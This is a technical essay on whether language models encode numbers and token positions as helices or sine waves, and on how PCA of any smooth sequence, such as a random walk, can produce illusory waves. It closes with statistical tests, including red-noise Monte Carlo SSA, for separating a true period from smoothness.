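These plots are weaker evidence than they look. If the hundred vectors were all equally long and at right angles to one another, so that 37 was no more similar to 38 or 47 than to 62, the regression would still find a column for each wave, and running the formula backwards would still return perfect circles. The plots are informative only alongside a measure of how much of the vectors the fit explains, or a test on numbers left out of the fit. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a helix to 80 percent of the numbers, and it still worked when they inserted its predictions for the other 20 percent into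 the model. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order did not work. The fit therefore depends on the order of the numbers, but shuffling destroys both smoothness and periodicity, so this comparison can't show which of the two matters.

### The case for period 100

Period 100 has the least support from the spectrum of the four periods, and Kantamneni and Tegmark included it despite their caution about low frequencies. Their transform of 360 vectors has no component with period 100, and the nearest it can measure are 90 and 120. A wave with period 100 also completes only one turn over the fitted range, so a slow bend in the number line could be mistaken for it.

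The fitted columns suggest the same problem. Most are nearly at right angles to one another, as expected if each wave had its own direction in the model, but the column for the sine with period 100 is similar to the linear one. Over 0 to 99, this sine and a straight line have a correlation of −0.78, which makes their contributions hard to separate by regression. If GPT-J stored size along one direction with slightly uneven spacing, the best fit would be a line plus some of this sine, with both columns pointing along that direction. The overlap fits this reading well, though the period-100 cosine, which rises and falls symmetrically, would require the representation to bend in some other direction.

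Kantamneni and Tegmark also tested the helix for continuity, following a suggestion by the interpretability researchers Olah and Jermyn that a multidimensional feature should have sensible in-between values. Midnight on Tuesday, for example, should lie between Tuesday and Wednesday. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a helix with a single period of 100 to all the numbers that don't end in 3, then projected 3, 13, 23 and so on up to 93 into the same space. Each landed roughly where it should, with 93, for example, between 89 and 95.

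This test supports a continuous curve, but any smooth sequence would pass it, periodic or not. Leaving out every number that ends in 3 would be a demanding test of period 10, since the fit would have to place an unseen last digit between 2 and 4, but a formula with only period 100 can't show this. The test also uses only whole numbers, each with its own trained vector, so it doesn't examine values between them, the kind of gap where Gupta and colleagues found steps in their weekday ring.

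Feucht and colleagues provide better support for period 100. For every period from 1 to 150, they trained one probe to predict the sine of the sum and another to predict its cosine from Llama-3.1-8B's vector at the last token of "a+b=". The probes reliably recovered periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The sums ranged from 2 to 200, so a wave with period 100 completed almost two cycles, making it harder to mistake for a slow trend. The result also suggests that the four-period formula is incomplete, at least for Llama, because it leaves out 20 and 50. However, Feucht and colleagues studied the representation of the answer, while Kantamneni and Tegmark studied that of the first number in the problem.

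### Sinusoidal probes across model families

Kantamneni and Tegmark also found helices in Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. For a broader range of models, the best evidence comes from probes designed to decode the exact number from an assumed sinusoidal code.

Each model has just one token vector for 42, so a probe can't learn 42 from several examples. It has to learn a pattern from other numbers and apply it to 42. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, built a probe for this purpose:

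$$f_{\sin}(x) = (W_{\text{out}}S)^{\top}(W_{\text{in}}x).$$

The trained matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ compresses a token vector $x$ to 100 numbers. The fixed matrix $S$ contains a list of sines and cosines for each integer from 0 to 999, and the trained matrix $W_{\text{out}}$ converts each list to the same 100 dimensions. The probe predicts the integer whose converted list best matches the compressed vector. It can predict an integer missing from the training data because $S$ still contains that integer's sines and cosines.

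Kadlčík and colleagues tested a sinusoidal probe on models from the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, using numbers left out of the probe's training. Its accuracy was close to perfect for nearly all the models. A linear probe, a probe linear in the logarithm of the number, and a probe with binary digits in place of waves were all less accurate. The comparison with binary digits isn't quite fair, since ten binary digits give a probe far fewer features than a large set of waves. The sinusoidal probe scored zero on random vectors and on shuffled number vectors, so its flexibility alone doesn't explain its accuracy.

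OLMo 2 32B was the exception. Its number vectors show little regularity in PCA plots, its spectrum is noisy, and the sinusoidal probe does poorly on it. Yet it got only 0.05 percent of additions wrong, while the 1B model of the same family, on which the probe did far better, got 22.21 percent wrong. Accurate addition evidently does not require a clean sinusoidal code in the token embeddings, though the model might build one in later layers.

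Number vectors that a probe can decode correctly may still help a model add. In the 1B Llama 3 model, the probe decoded four numbers incorrectly: 0, 4, 977 and 999. Kadlčík and colleagues adjusted the vectors for these numbers until the probe decoded them correctly, and the model's error rate on additions involving them fell from 17.6 to 13.0 percent. This evidence is only suggestive because it covers just four numbers.

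*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) extended the work from token tables to the layers inside the models. Each feature in its probe is a single wave whose frequency, phase and amplitude are learned. On numbers in ordinary text, such as recipes and medical notes, the probe's accuracy was above 90 percent in most cases, and most of the scores below 80 percent came from the first or last layer. A probe trained on all the other layers could read numbers from a held-out middle layer almost perfectly, so the representation seems to change little between layers. Probes trained on ordinary text also worked on arithmetic prompts, but those trained only on arithmetic prompts did badly on ordinary text.

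They also report that different models' number vectors share the same 63 strongest frequencies. They chose 63 because it was the largest number at which agreement was perfect, which makes the match less striking. Vectors for ordinary word fragments agreed less, but there is no reason to expect those vectors to vary smoothly along an arbitrary ordering. Smoothness alone would make number vectors agree on many of the lowest frequencies.

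### A circle for each decimal digit

*Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) starts from the mistakes models make in addition. When a model gets a sum of 833 wrong, it is more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 834. Levy and Geva had Llama 3 8B solve 5,000 addition problems with seven numbers each, and most wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. With four to eight numbers to add, about 80 percent of the wrong answers had only one wrong digit, often not the last. The model was also about as good at comparing two numbers that differed only in the last digit as two that differed only in the hundreds digit. A model that stored each number as a point on a line should be worse at comparing the closer pair.

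A separate linear probe for each digit position maps the model's vector to two coordinates, with the digit $d$ as the target point $(\cos 2\pi d/10,\ \sin 2\pi d/10)$. The angle of the output gives the digit. On numbers up to 2,000 left out of training, the probes got every digit right 91 percent of the time for Llama 3 8B and 92 percent for Mistral 7B. In most other bases, accuracy was below 20 percent. A digit code is less surprising in Mistral, whose tokenizer splits numbers into single digits, than in Llama 3, which has one token for each number up to 999.

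A single probe for the whole number, with all 2,000 values on one circle, succeeded less than 1 percent of the time. Neighbouring numbers on that circle are 0.18 degrees apart, so a tiny error gives the wrong answer. This result is compatible with the near-perfect readings of Kadlčík and colleagues, because their sinusoidal probe combines many waves, and the fast ones separate neighbours widely.

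Levy and Geva suggest that representing numbers digit by digit protects against noise. An error of 1 percent turns 120 into 121 on a number line, but is too small to change any digit when each is represented separately. Kantamneni and Tegmark found support for this idea in GPT-J. A straight line fitted its number vectors with an $R^2$ of 0.997, yet adding positions along that line gave the right answer for less than 20 percent of the sums below 100, while GPT-J got more than 80 percent of them right.

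To test whether Llama uses the digit circles, Levy and Geva reversed the vector's components along the two directions of one probe, which should move the digit halfway around its circle and so add 5 to it, modulo 10. In the prompt "375 + 0 =", doing this to the tens digit should produce 325. The intervention produced exactly the intended number in 10 to 15 percent of cases, depending on the digit, and came close in about half. Substituting a random number would succeed 0.1 percent of the time, so the effect is real. But they had to enlarge the reversed components 19-fold, and most attempts still missed, which suggests that the model also represents the number in some other form.

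### Is a digit code a different claim from a helix?

For the last digit, the two descriptions overlap almost completely. A function of the last digit can take ten separate values, so describing it requires ten coefficients. One is for a constant, eight are for sine-cosine pairs with periods 10, 5, 10/3 and 2.5, and one is for an alternating term with period 2. Together these terms can reproduce any function of the last digit exactly.

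The identity behind the theorem of Fu and colleagues makes the link precise. Let $\mu_r$ be the average vector of the numbers that end in $r$, $\mu$ the average of all $N$ vectors, and $P(\nu)$ the power at frequency $\nu$. If $N$ is a multiple of ten, then

$$\frac{1}{10}\sum_{r=0}^{9}\lVert \mu_r-\mu\rVert^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\ell=1}^{9}P(\ell/10).$$

The left side measures how far apart the averages for the ten digits are. The right side adds up the power at periods 10, 5, 10/3, 2.5 and 2, counting mirror-image frequencies. A model can't separate these averages without producing power at one or more of those periods, so spikes at 2, 5 and 10 don't favour a helix over a digit code. What can distinguish them is how the power divides among the periods:

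| Arrangement of the ten last digits | Periods with power |
|---|---|
| Ten unrelated directions, equally long | 10, 5, 10/3, 2.5 and 2, with peaks of equal height |
| One circle, with 9 next to 0 | 10 only |
| Two points, for even and odd | 2 only |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix | 10, 5 and 2 |

The helix is therefore a digit code that lacks two of the five periods, 2.5 and about 3.3. Zhou and colleagues did find a peak at 2.5 in GPT-2 XL's number vectors, and after they fine-tuned the model on multiplication, its layer outputs had peaks at all five periods. Models may well use more periods to represent the last digit than the formula includes.

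Levy and Geva's circular probes can't show whether the model itself arranges digits in a circle. For the last digit, the probe's target circle is exactly the helix's period-10 pair, but a linear map can also send ten unrelated directions to ten points on a circle, so the probe could succeed either way.

The two claims differ on the tens digit. In a digit code, the numbers from 30 to 39 share one point on the tens circle, at 108 degrees, and 40 jumps to 144. On the helix's period-100 circle, consecutive numbers are always 3.6 degrees apart, so 39 is next to 40. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe decimal digits as a generalized helix with periods 10, 100 and so on, which is a close approximation. Over 0 to 99, about 97 percent of the power of the stepped tens circle is at period 100. Most of the rest is at periods of about 11.1 and 9.1, which are easy to miss because they are close to the spike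 at 10.

The difference matters more for addition. To add 37 and 48 digit by digit, a model has to carry 1 to the tens, because 7 and 8 make more than ten. On the smooth period-100 circle, 0.37 of a turn plus 0.48 of a turn is 0.85 of a turn, which gives 85 with no separate carry. When GPT-J gives a wrong number, the number is 10 too low 45.7 percent of the time and 10 too high 27.9 percent of the time. This tendency to land on a neighbouring ten is evidence against a code in which the tens digits are ten unrelated symbols, but it doesn't decide between the digit-by-digit and smooth-circle accounts.

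## What PCA draws from any smooth sequence

Positions or numbers that are close together in their sequence have similar vectors. This alone is enough to make PCA produce waves, and three of these waves plotted together can look like a helix, even if nothing in the sequence repeats.

### Why constant diagonals give waves

Suppose the dot product of two items depends only on the distance $d$ between them, and write it as $g(d)$. Each diagonal of the Gram matrix then repeats a single value, with $g(0)$ down the middle, $g(1)$ on either side of it, and so on. Suppose also that the $N$ items form a closed loop, with distances counted around the loop. To find the eigenvectors, multiply the matrix by a cosine wave that makes $k$ full cycles around the loop. The result at item $i$ is

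$$\sum_j g(i-j)\cos\frac{2\pi kj}{N} \;=\; \left[\sum_d g(d)\cos\frac{2\pi kd}{N}\right]\cos\frac{2\pi ki}{N}.$$

The sine terms cancel because $g$ is the same in both directions. This leaves the original wave times the number in brackets, so the wave is an eigenvector and that number is its eigenvalue. A sine wave of the same frequency has the same eigenvalue, so components on a loop come in pairs with equal variance.

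For the four seasons in the earlier example, the values of $g$ around the loop are 5, −1, −3 and −1. One cycle gives 5 + 0 + 3 + 0 = 8, for both the sine and the cosine, and two cycles give 5 + 1 − 3 + 1 = 4. These sums match the eigenvalues found before. Physicists find the same result in regular grids of atoms or spins. *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems* (Park, 2024) relates the principal components of such a grid to its Fourier modes when the statistics are the same everywhere on the grid.

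The function $g$ affects only the eigenvalues. The eigenvectors are sines and cosines whatever $g$ is, so someone who sees smooth waves in the components learns almost nothing about the data beyond its translation symmetry. The eigenvalues are more useful because they give the variance at each frequency. If similarity fades gradually with distance, the slowest waves account for most of the variance. If a hundred items on a loop have $g(d)=\cos(2\pi d/10)$, a single sine-cosine pair with period 10 accounts for all of it.

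### Cutting the loop open

Positions in a text don't wrap around, and neither do the integers from 0 to 99. The calculation then fails near the ends, because the first item has no neighbours on one side and some terms of the sum are missing. Four items are enough to show what happens. Let the dot products be 3, 2, 1 and 0 at distances 0, 1, 2 and 3. PCA subtracts the mean vector, which changes the Gram matrix $G$ into $G_c$:

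$$G=\begin{pmatrix}3&2&1&0\\2&3&2&1\\1&2&3&2\\0&1&2&3\end{pmatrix},\qquad G_c=\begin{pmatrix}1.75&0.25&-0.75&-1.25\\0.25&0.75&-0.25&-0.75\\-0.75&-0.25&0.75&0.25\\-1.25&-0.75&0.25&1.75\end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvectors of $G_c$, scaled as before, give each item's coordinates:

| Component | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Eigenvalue | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.21 | 0.50 | −0.50 | −1.21 | 3.41 | 68% |
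| 2 | 0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 20% |
| 3 | 0.21 | −0.50 | 0.50 | −0.21 | 0.59 | 12% |

Each row is a cosine sampled at four points. Component $k$ is proportional to $\cos(\pi k(i-\tfrac12)/4)$ at item $i$, so it makes $k$ half-cycles from one end to the other. The cosines are exact for a sequence of any length when similarity falls linearly with distance, as it does here, and approximate when it falls in other ways.

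Walking along the line and then back again makes a loop twice as long, which helps explain why the sines have disappeared. A wave on this loop fits the line only if it has the same values on the way back as on the way out. Cosines that peak at the turning points meet this condition, but the matching sines don't. A cosine with $k$ full cycles around the loop has $k$ half-cycles on the line.

For a long sequence, let an angle $\theta$ run from 0 at one end to $\pi$ at the other. The first three coordinates are then proportional to

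$$\cos\theta,\qquad \tfrac12\cos 2\theta,\qquad \tfrac13\cos 3\theta.$$

Plotting the second principal component against the first gives a U. In three dimensions, the curve resembles one turn of a corkscrew, with the first component moving steadily from one end to the other while the second and third circle its axis a little more than once.

Higher components can imitate a helix more closely. Components $k$ and $k+1$ have phases $k\theta$ and $(k+1)\theta$, which differ by $\theta$. In the middle of the sequence this difference is a quarter cycle, so the two components trace something close to a circle. Towards the ends they move into step or into opposition, and the circle flattens into a line. *Spaghetti's Shadows are Spirali-Shaped* (2020), a blog post with a short derivation of these waves, includes a program that plots components 1, 4 and 5 of a random walk. It warns that someone looking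 at such a plot might well conclude that the path was going in circles.

### The random walk

A random walk adds an independent random step each time. Neighbouring points are close together, but the walk has no period and doesn't head toward any particular point. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out what PCA produces when applied to such a walk. Other researchers had applied PCA to a network's weights at successive moments in training and found that a few components held most of the variance.

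Two random steps in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular. By Pythagoras, the squared distance between two points on the walk is therefore close to the number of steps between them times the squared length of one step. The four items above follow this rule exactly, because the squared distance between two items $d$ apart is $3+3-2g(d)=2d$. They therefore form a walk of perpendicular steps, each with squared length 2. The random walk's raw dot products, unlike those of the four items, aren't constant along the diagonals of the Gram matrix, because the walk keeps moving away from its start. Subtracting the mean removes this difference, since the centred Gram matrix depends only on the distances between points.

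For a walk of $n$ steps whose average squared length is 1, the coordinate at step $t$ on component $k$ is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\lambda_k}{n}}\,\cos\frac{\pi kt}{n},\qquad \lambda_k=\frac{1}{2\left[1-\cos(\pi k/n)\right]}\approx\frac{n^2}{\pi^2k^2}.$$

The eigenvalues of a long walk add up to about $n^2/6$, so component $k$ has a share of

$$\rho_k=\frac{6}{\pi^2k^2}$$

of the variance. This gives 61 percent for the first component, 15 percent for the second and 7 percent for the third, or 83 percent together. Twelve components hold about 95 percent. The concentration is surprising, because the walk is equally likely to step in any direction. However, a slow bend involves many steps moving points the same way, while in a fast wave their effects largely cancel.

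Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein tested the formula on 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions. The predicted and observed waves generally differed by less than the thickness of the plotted lines. Plotting any two components against each other gave a Lissajous curve.

Their proof assumes many more dimensions than steps, but GPT-2 small has 1,024 positions and 768 dimensions. This probably matters little for the leading components. In a run with 1,000 uneven random steps in 1,000 dimensions, the curves were noisier but kept their shape. *The purposeful drunkard*, a 2025 post on the same illusion, shows it growing stronger as dimensions are added. A walk in 5 dimensions still looks random in its top two components, 250 points in 25 dimensions already look suspiciously orderly, and a path in 500 dimensions looks deliberate. One commenter reports that the first component tends to hold at least 61 percent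 of the variance even when steps far outnumber dimensions.

The way distances grow also explains why PCA finds a straight line in some ordered data and waves in other data. If distance is proportional to the gap between two items, as with points on a ruler, PCA finds one component. If the *squared* distance is proportional to the gap, PCA finds the same series of cosines as for a random walk. The distances between GPT-J's number vectors grow less than proportionally to the gap, so the vectors can't be evenly spaced along a straight line, and a smooth curve through them must bend, whether or not the model uses decimal digits.

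### Momentum, drift and a pull towards the centre

The seven-point gap between the random walk's 83 percent and the 90 percent for GPT-2 small's position table is not evidence of a real helix. The 83 percent figure comes from one particular null model, and equally aperiodic sequences can give higher or lower totals.

For example, a walk can have momentum. Each step keeps a fraction $\gamma$ of the previous step and adds a new random part, which makes the path smoother. The formula of Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein for this case can be written as

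$$\lambda_k=\frac{1}{\left[2-2\cos(\pi k/n)\right]\left[1+\gamma^2-2\gamma\cos(\pi k/n)\right]}.$$

The second bracket grows with $k$, so momentum reduces the variance in the faster waves. This effect disappears over an infinite walk but can be large over a finite one. With $\gamma=0.97$ and 1,000 steps, the formula gives the first three components about 66, 16 and 7 percent of the variance, or 89 percent in total. This nearly matches the total for GPT-2 small, even though the walk has no period. An exact helix fits entirely into three dimensions, and noise lowers its share, so a noisy helix could also have this total. The total therefore neither confirms nor rules out a helix.

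If the steps have a constant bias, the walk drifts. On a long enough walk, the first component follows the drift and the rest behave like those of an unbiased walk. A random walk with drift can therefore produce a linear component and several waves, which is the general form of the number helix.

Walks can also have a pull towards a centre, which makes each new position

$$x_t=(1-\alpha)\,x_{t-1}+\xi_t,$$

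where $\xi_t$ is the random step and $\alpha$ the strength of the pull. With $\alpha=0$ this is the ordinary walk, and with $\alpha=1$ each point is independent of the last. A walk that starts at the centre first moves away from it like an ordinary walk. After about $1/(\alpha(2-\alpha))$ steps, the pull balances the random steps. In high dimensions the walk then wanders over a sphere instead of returning to the centre. With $\alpha=0.01$, this takes around 50 steps, and the sphere's radius is about seven typical step lengths.

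This may be a better null model for GPT-2's position vectors than the free walk, because Gibson found that their lengths vary only moderately after the first hundred positions. The pull also limits how far apart two points can get, so the slowest waves no longer hold such a large share of the variance. In simulations of 1,000 steps, Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein found the usual curves almost unchanged at $\alpha=0.0001$, visibly distorted at 0.001 and unrecognizable at 0.1. The first three components of a pulled walk can therefore hold much less than 83 percent of the variance, even though the walk contains no period.

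A sequence that resembles a random walk can still be meaningful. They also recorded the weights of ResNet-50-v2, an image-recognition network with about 25 million parameters, during training. The path in the middle of training strongly resembled a random walk, with some extra variance on the first component, even though the network was learning to classify images. A position table could likewise have exactly the components of a smooth walk, which would remove the evidence for a period, and still encode where each token is.

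### Waves from shifted copies

The neuroscientist Maxwell Shinn named the effect "phantom oscillations" in *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (PNAS, 2023). Shinn showed that PCA can produce oscillating components from data that doesn't oscillate if the data has either smoothness in time or space, as in the random walk, or a shift, where the same signal appears earlier in some recordings and later in others. Nearly all recordings of brain activity have at least one of these properties.

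The effect of small shifts follows from a Taylor expansion. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* considers neurons that all respond with the same bell-shaped bump $z(t)$, each with its own strength $a_i$ and a slightly different delay. If neuron $i$'s bump is shifted by $\tau_i$, its response is

$$a_i z(t+\tau_i)\approx a_i z(t)+a_i\tau_i z'(t).$$

Without the shifts, PCA would find one component, the bump. The shifts add a second component shaped like the bump's slope, which rises above zero and then falls below it. The next term in the expansion adds a shape that crosses zero twice. Plotted in order, the components look like faster and faster waves, although each neuron's activity rose and fell only once.

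Larger shifts can make PCA return pure sines and cosines. The blogger Konstantin (2012) built a vector of 250 entries from 50 random levels, each repeated five times, and made 1,000 copies, each rotated by a random amount so that entries pushed off one end came back at the other. Pairs of entries the same distance apart then have roughly the same covariance across the copies, because every starting point is equally likely. The data effectively lies on a closed loop, and PCA returns sine and cosine waves even though the original vector was jagged and random.

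This case is relevant to the overlapping positional features that a sparse autoencoder found in GPT-2 small. If those features were identical bumps spaced evenly along the sequence, the dot product of two positions would depend on how many bumps they share, and so on the distance between them. Away from the ends, the Gram matrix would then have constant diagonals, and PCA would produce waves even though no single feature oscillates. The real features may not be identical or evenly spaced, but the example shows that the same vectors can be described as local patches or as waves.

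In *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, a commentary on Shinn's paper, Dyer and Kording (2023) note that very different datasets can have the same principal components, because PCA uses only variances and correlations. They illustrate this with a Gaussian cloud, a mixture of several clouds, and points arranged in the shape of a dinosaur. They also note that jPCA, a variant of PCA that neuroscientists use to search directly for rotating activity, can find rotations in data that has none.

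### Gene maps and horseshoes

Geneticists had already encountered this problem in maps. In the 1990s, Luca Cavalli-Sforza and colleagues plotted principal components of human gene frequencies across continents and read some of the resulting gradients and waves as traces of ancient migrations. In 2008, John Novembre and Matthew Stephens showed that similar patterns appear when neighbouring populations resemble each other more than distant ones, even without any particular migration. The migrations may still have happened, but the waves are poor evidence for them. In 2012, Frichot, Schoville and colleagues combined PCA with a model of how similarity falls with distance to remove this effect from the maps (*Correcting Principal Component Maps for Effects of Spatial Autocorrelation*).

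Statisticians call the flat version of the curve a horseshoe. It appears when archaeologists order graves by age and when ecologists compare sites along a slope. In *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008) found two horseshoes in the votes of the 2005 US House of Representatives. They compared 401 members over 669 roll calls using multidimensional scaling, a close relative of PCA that starts from distances. Each party formed its own horseshoe, with members arranged along it roughly from left to right.

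Their explanation begins with legislators evenly spaced along a line. If the method received the exact distances, it would return the line. They instead made dissimilarity level off as the gap grew, using $1-e^{-|x-y|}$ on a line of length 1, because real voting data is most reliable for members who vote alike. The leading eigenvectors are then approximately

$$\sin\!\big(3.67(x-\tfrac12)\big),\qquad \cos\!\big(6.39(x-\tfrac12)\big),$$

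up to an added constant. These make about 1.17 and 2.03 half-cycles over the line, slightly more than the whole numbers of the random walk. The first wave therefore passes its peak just before each end, which curls the tips of the U inwards and turns it into a horseshoe. The first three components have 52, 18 and 8 percent of the variance, a little flatter than for the random walk.

The half-cycle counts rise further if similarity fades faster relative to the length of the line. Repeating the calculation of Diaconis and colleagues with a very fast decay gives about 2, 2.9 and 4 half-cycles for the first three components. These components still cross zero one, two and three times, so counting zero crossings is safer than measuring half-cycles when the ends of a sequence are distorted.

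### When a turning point means something

Bends in such a plot can be meaningful, but *The purposeful drunkard* describes a case of reading too much into them. The writer and Nina Panickssery were studying small networks trained on modular addition (addition that wraps around, like hours on a clock). They plotted the path of a random sampling process in its top two components. The path looked so orderly that they concluded the process must still be drifting in some hidden direction, although every other measurement indicated that it had settled.

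A reply under the post warns against overcorrecting. It suggests that when a process develops in stages, such as a network learning one skill and then another, PCA's first component tends to track how far the development has progressed. The second component would then reverse direction near the midpoint of development, which may be far from the midpoint in time. The commenter had proved only part of this and advised readers to treat it with caution.

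An off-centre turn can plausibly contain information about speed, because a smooth sequence should turn near the middle only if it moves at a constant speed. If the early steps are larger, more of the total change happens early and the turning point should shift towards the start. In the OpenAI versions of GPT-2, the first hundred position vectors are unusually far apart, so these models' curves should be uneven for this reason alone.

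Measurements other than PCA can help interpret a PCA plot. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) used PCA to compare how small transformers developed over 150,000 training steps while learning to solve regression problems from examples in the prompt. A leading direction separated memorizing the training tasks from learning a general method. The paper attributes this development to a changing trade-off between the models' error and their complexity, both measured separately from the PCA. A bend in a plot of position or number vectors likewise needs some evidence from outside the plot before it counts as a landmark.

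### What smoothness predicts

For evenly spaced items on an open line, with similarity that fades steadily with distance, PCA should give the following pattern:

- The components have about 1, 2, 3 and so on half-cycles over the whole range, in that order. Even when the ends distort the waves, component $k$ should cross zero $k$ times. A strong linear drift can take the first place and push the waves down by one.
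- Variance falls as frequency rises. In the plain random walk, the first component has 4 times the variance of the second, and the second has 2.25 times that of the third. Momentum makes the fall steeper and a pull towards the centre makes it gentler, but no frequency should stand clearly above the slower frequencies next to it.
- The periods stretch with the range analysed. Component $k$ has a period of about $2n/k$ for $n$ items, so the third component has a period near 683 over 1,024 positions and near 341 over 512. A component tied to the last decimal digit has a period of 10 over any range long enough to show it.
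- No two components form an equal sine-cosine pair. Components 10 and 11 of a random walk differ in variance by only 21 percent, and in the middle of the range they look a quarter cycle apart, but their frequencies differ by half a cycle over the full length. A true pair stays a quarter cycle apart from end to end. This applies only to an open line. For months, weekdays and anything else that wraps around, smoothness alone predicts equal pairs.

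## Tests that separate a period from smoothness

Researchers can test each of these predictions. They first have to define smoothness, because under one natural definition no helix can pass the tests.

### What the control has to leave out

Artificial vectors with the same similarity as the real ones at every distance can't serve as a control for autocorrelation, because PCA produces the same helix from them. PCA depends only on the Gram matrix, and if each diagonal of that matrix is constant, the similarities at all distances determine every entry. The artificial vectors then form the same set of points as the real ones, apart from a rotation or mirror image.

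An exact helix makes the problem plain. For a helix with radius $r$, period $T$ and a rise of $c$ per step, the squared distance between two items $d$ steps apart is

$$2r^2\left[1-\cos\frac{2\pi d}{T}\right]+c^2d^2.$$

This depends only on $d$, so artificial vectors that matched it would form another exact helix. A common way to make artificial time series is to randomise the phase of each Fourier component but keep its strength. This method has the same flaw, because it preserves any spike in the spectrum.

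The control should therefore keep only the steady decline of similarity with distance. The cosine term makes a helix depart from that decline. With $r=1$, $c=0.05$ and $T=10$, the squared distance is 4.06 between items five steps apart but only 0.25 between items ten steps apart. In a random walk, the expected distance always grows with the number of steps.

### Changing the range

If a period stretches or shrinks with the range analysed, smoothness can explain it. The range has to change enough to make the shift in period visible. Yedidia reran PCA on GPT-2's positions 100 to 1,023, but for a smooth sequence this would have shortened the third component's period only from about 683 to about 616, which is hard to see in a plot. Analysing only half the positions would halve the period.

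The range also has to hold several cycles, so this test can't say much about period 100 in the numbers 0 to 99.

A period that stays the same as the window width changes can still be an accident. Climate scientists faced this problem when they looked for oscillations in temperature records with singular systems analysis (SSA), which slides a window along a series and runs PCA on the successive views. Allen and Smith (1996), in *Monte Carlo SSA*, point out that any finite stretch of noise has more power than average at some frequencies, and that components tend to appear at those frequencies over a range of window widths. In their test series, a pair of pure noise components suggested the same period at every width they tried. Comparing ranges that don't overlap is a better check, because the same accident would have to happen in both positions 0 to 511 and positions 512 to 1,023.

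### Looking for equal pairs

Allen and Smith show that a sine and a cosine with the same period and variance can appear without a real oscillation, and that a real oscillation can fail to produce such a pair. These pairs look like good evidence of an oscillation because smoothness on an open line gives each component a different frequency, and many climate researchers treated them as such.

Pure smooth noise can form pairs unless the record is infinitely long, and a short record or a trend can be enough to create one. Allen found that the warming trend in the global temperature record effectively forced a pair to appear, and that this pair suggested an oscillation lasting decades. The same could happen with number vectors, which combine a strong linear trend with smaller variations.

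Real oscillations can also fail to produce clean pairs. If an unrelated component has nearly the same variance as the sine, PCA can return any mixture of the two, and the mixtures may not look like waves. The alternation between even and odd numbers has no sine, so it can never form a pair, and a test that required pairs would reject period 2 however strong it was.

### Comparing a spike with its neighbours

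A smooth sequence has a sloping spectrum, so a spike has to stand out against its neighbours and not just against the whole spectrum. Fu and colleagues divide their spectra by the median power before plotting them, which keeps the shape of every peak, but the heights can mislead. A random walk has no period, yet its power at period 100 is about 507 times its median power, and at period 10 it is about 5 times the median. In a sequence of 100 items, the frequencies on either side of period 10 have periods of about 11.1 and 9.1. The walk's power at period 10 is 97 percent of the average power at those two frequencies, so there is no spike.

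The Fourier transform also treats the sequence as a loop, so any difference between the last item and the first acts as a jump. In a random walk, this jump adds power at every frequency. The added power falls smoothly as frequency rises, so it inflates the long periods without creating a peak.

A sharp peak at period 10 is very hard to get from smoothness, but it doesn't show where the period came from. Even plain counts of how often each number occurs in the training text have spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10.

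### Comparing with artificial smooth data

The most complete of these tests compares the real data with many artificial datasets that are smooth but have no period. Allen and Smith chose their artificial data to fit the physics. The ground and the oceans hold heat, so a warm month tends to follow a warm month. Climate scientists therefore have no reason to expect white noise, in which every value is independent, and they learn nothing by rejecting it.

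They use the random walk with a pull towards the centre, which statisticians call AR(1) noise, or red noise. If the pull has strength $\alpha$, similarity at distance $d$ is proportional to $(1-\alpha)^d$, a steady decline with no preferred frequency. The test then has four steps:

1. Run PCA on the real series. Keep the components, which are the columns of a matrix $E_D$, and the variance of the data along each one.
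2. Estimate the strength of the pull and the size of the random steps from the series.
3. Generate a large number of artificial series with those settings. For each one, compute the covariance matrix $C_R$ and the variance along the *real* components, which is the diagonal of $E_D^{\top}C_R E_D$.
4. Look for real components with more variance than nearly all of the artificial series have in the same direction.

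To pass the test, a component must have more variance than red noise would put into a wave of the same shape. Its rank among the other components doesn't matter. Allen and Smith tried the test on a series of short bursts of oscillation buried in red noise. The pair of components that carried the oscillation ranked below several that were pure noise. The noise components had more variance than the pair, but no more than red noise normally has in such slow shapes, so the test correctly did not flag them.

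In two historical temperature records, the test showed much weaker evidence for oscillations over years or decades than earlier work had suggested. In an index of the Southern Oscillation, the seesaw in air pressure linked to El Niño, it detected several oscillations clearly above the noise.

The test can also give false positives when it checks many frequencies. A spectrum of 360 numbers has 180 separate frequencies, and if noise exceeds the threshold one time in forty at each, about four or five will pass by chance. This is a minor problem for periods 2, 5 and 10, which anyone could have predicted from the decimal system, but a bigger one for positions, where nobody predicted the periods.

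A strong oscillation also adds to the variance used to estimate the noise, so the artificial series vary too much and can make weaker oscillations hard to detect. To correct for this, Allen and Smith add the oscillation already found to the artificial data and test what remains. For numbers, the equivalent would be to include the linear trend and the last digit in the artificial data before testing for period 100.

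The artificial data can also be too flexible. If each value depends on the previous two instead of one, the noise can oscillate, so failing to reject it is little evidence against a period. Matching the whole autocorrelation causes a more severe version of this problem.

A steady decline in similarity can produce small peaks in the spectrum if it has a sharp corner. Suppose similarity falls in a straight line to zero at distance $w$ and stays there, as it would if each position switched on a fixed block of features. The spectrum then has a low, broad bump at a period of about $0.7w$, with about 5 percent of the power of the slowest waves. Red noise has no bump like this, so a test against it could report a period that comes only from the width of the blocks. A spike from the last digit is much narrower, because the pattern repeats at a constant interval over the whole range.

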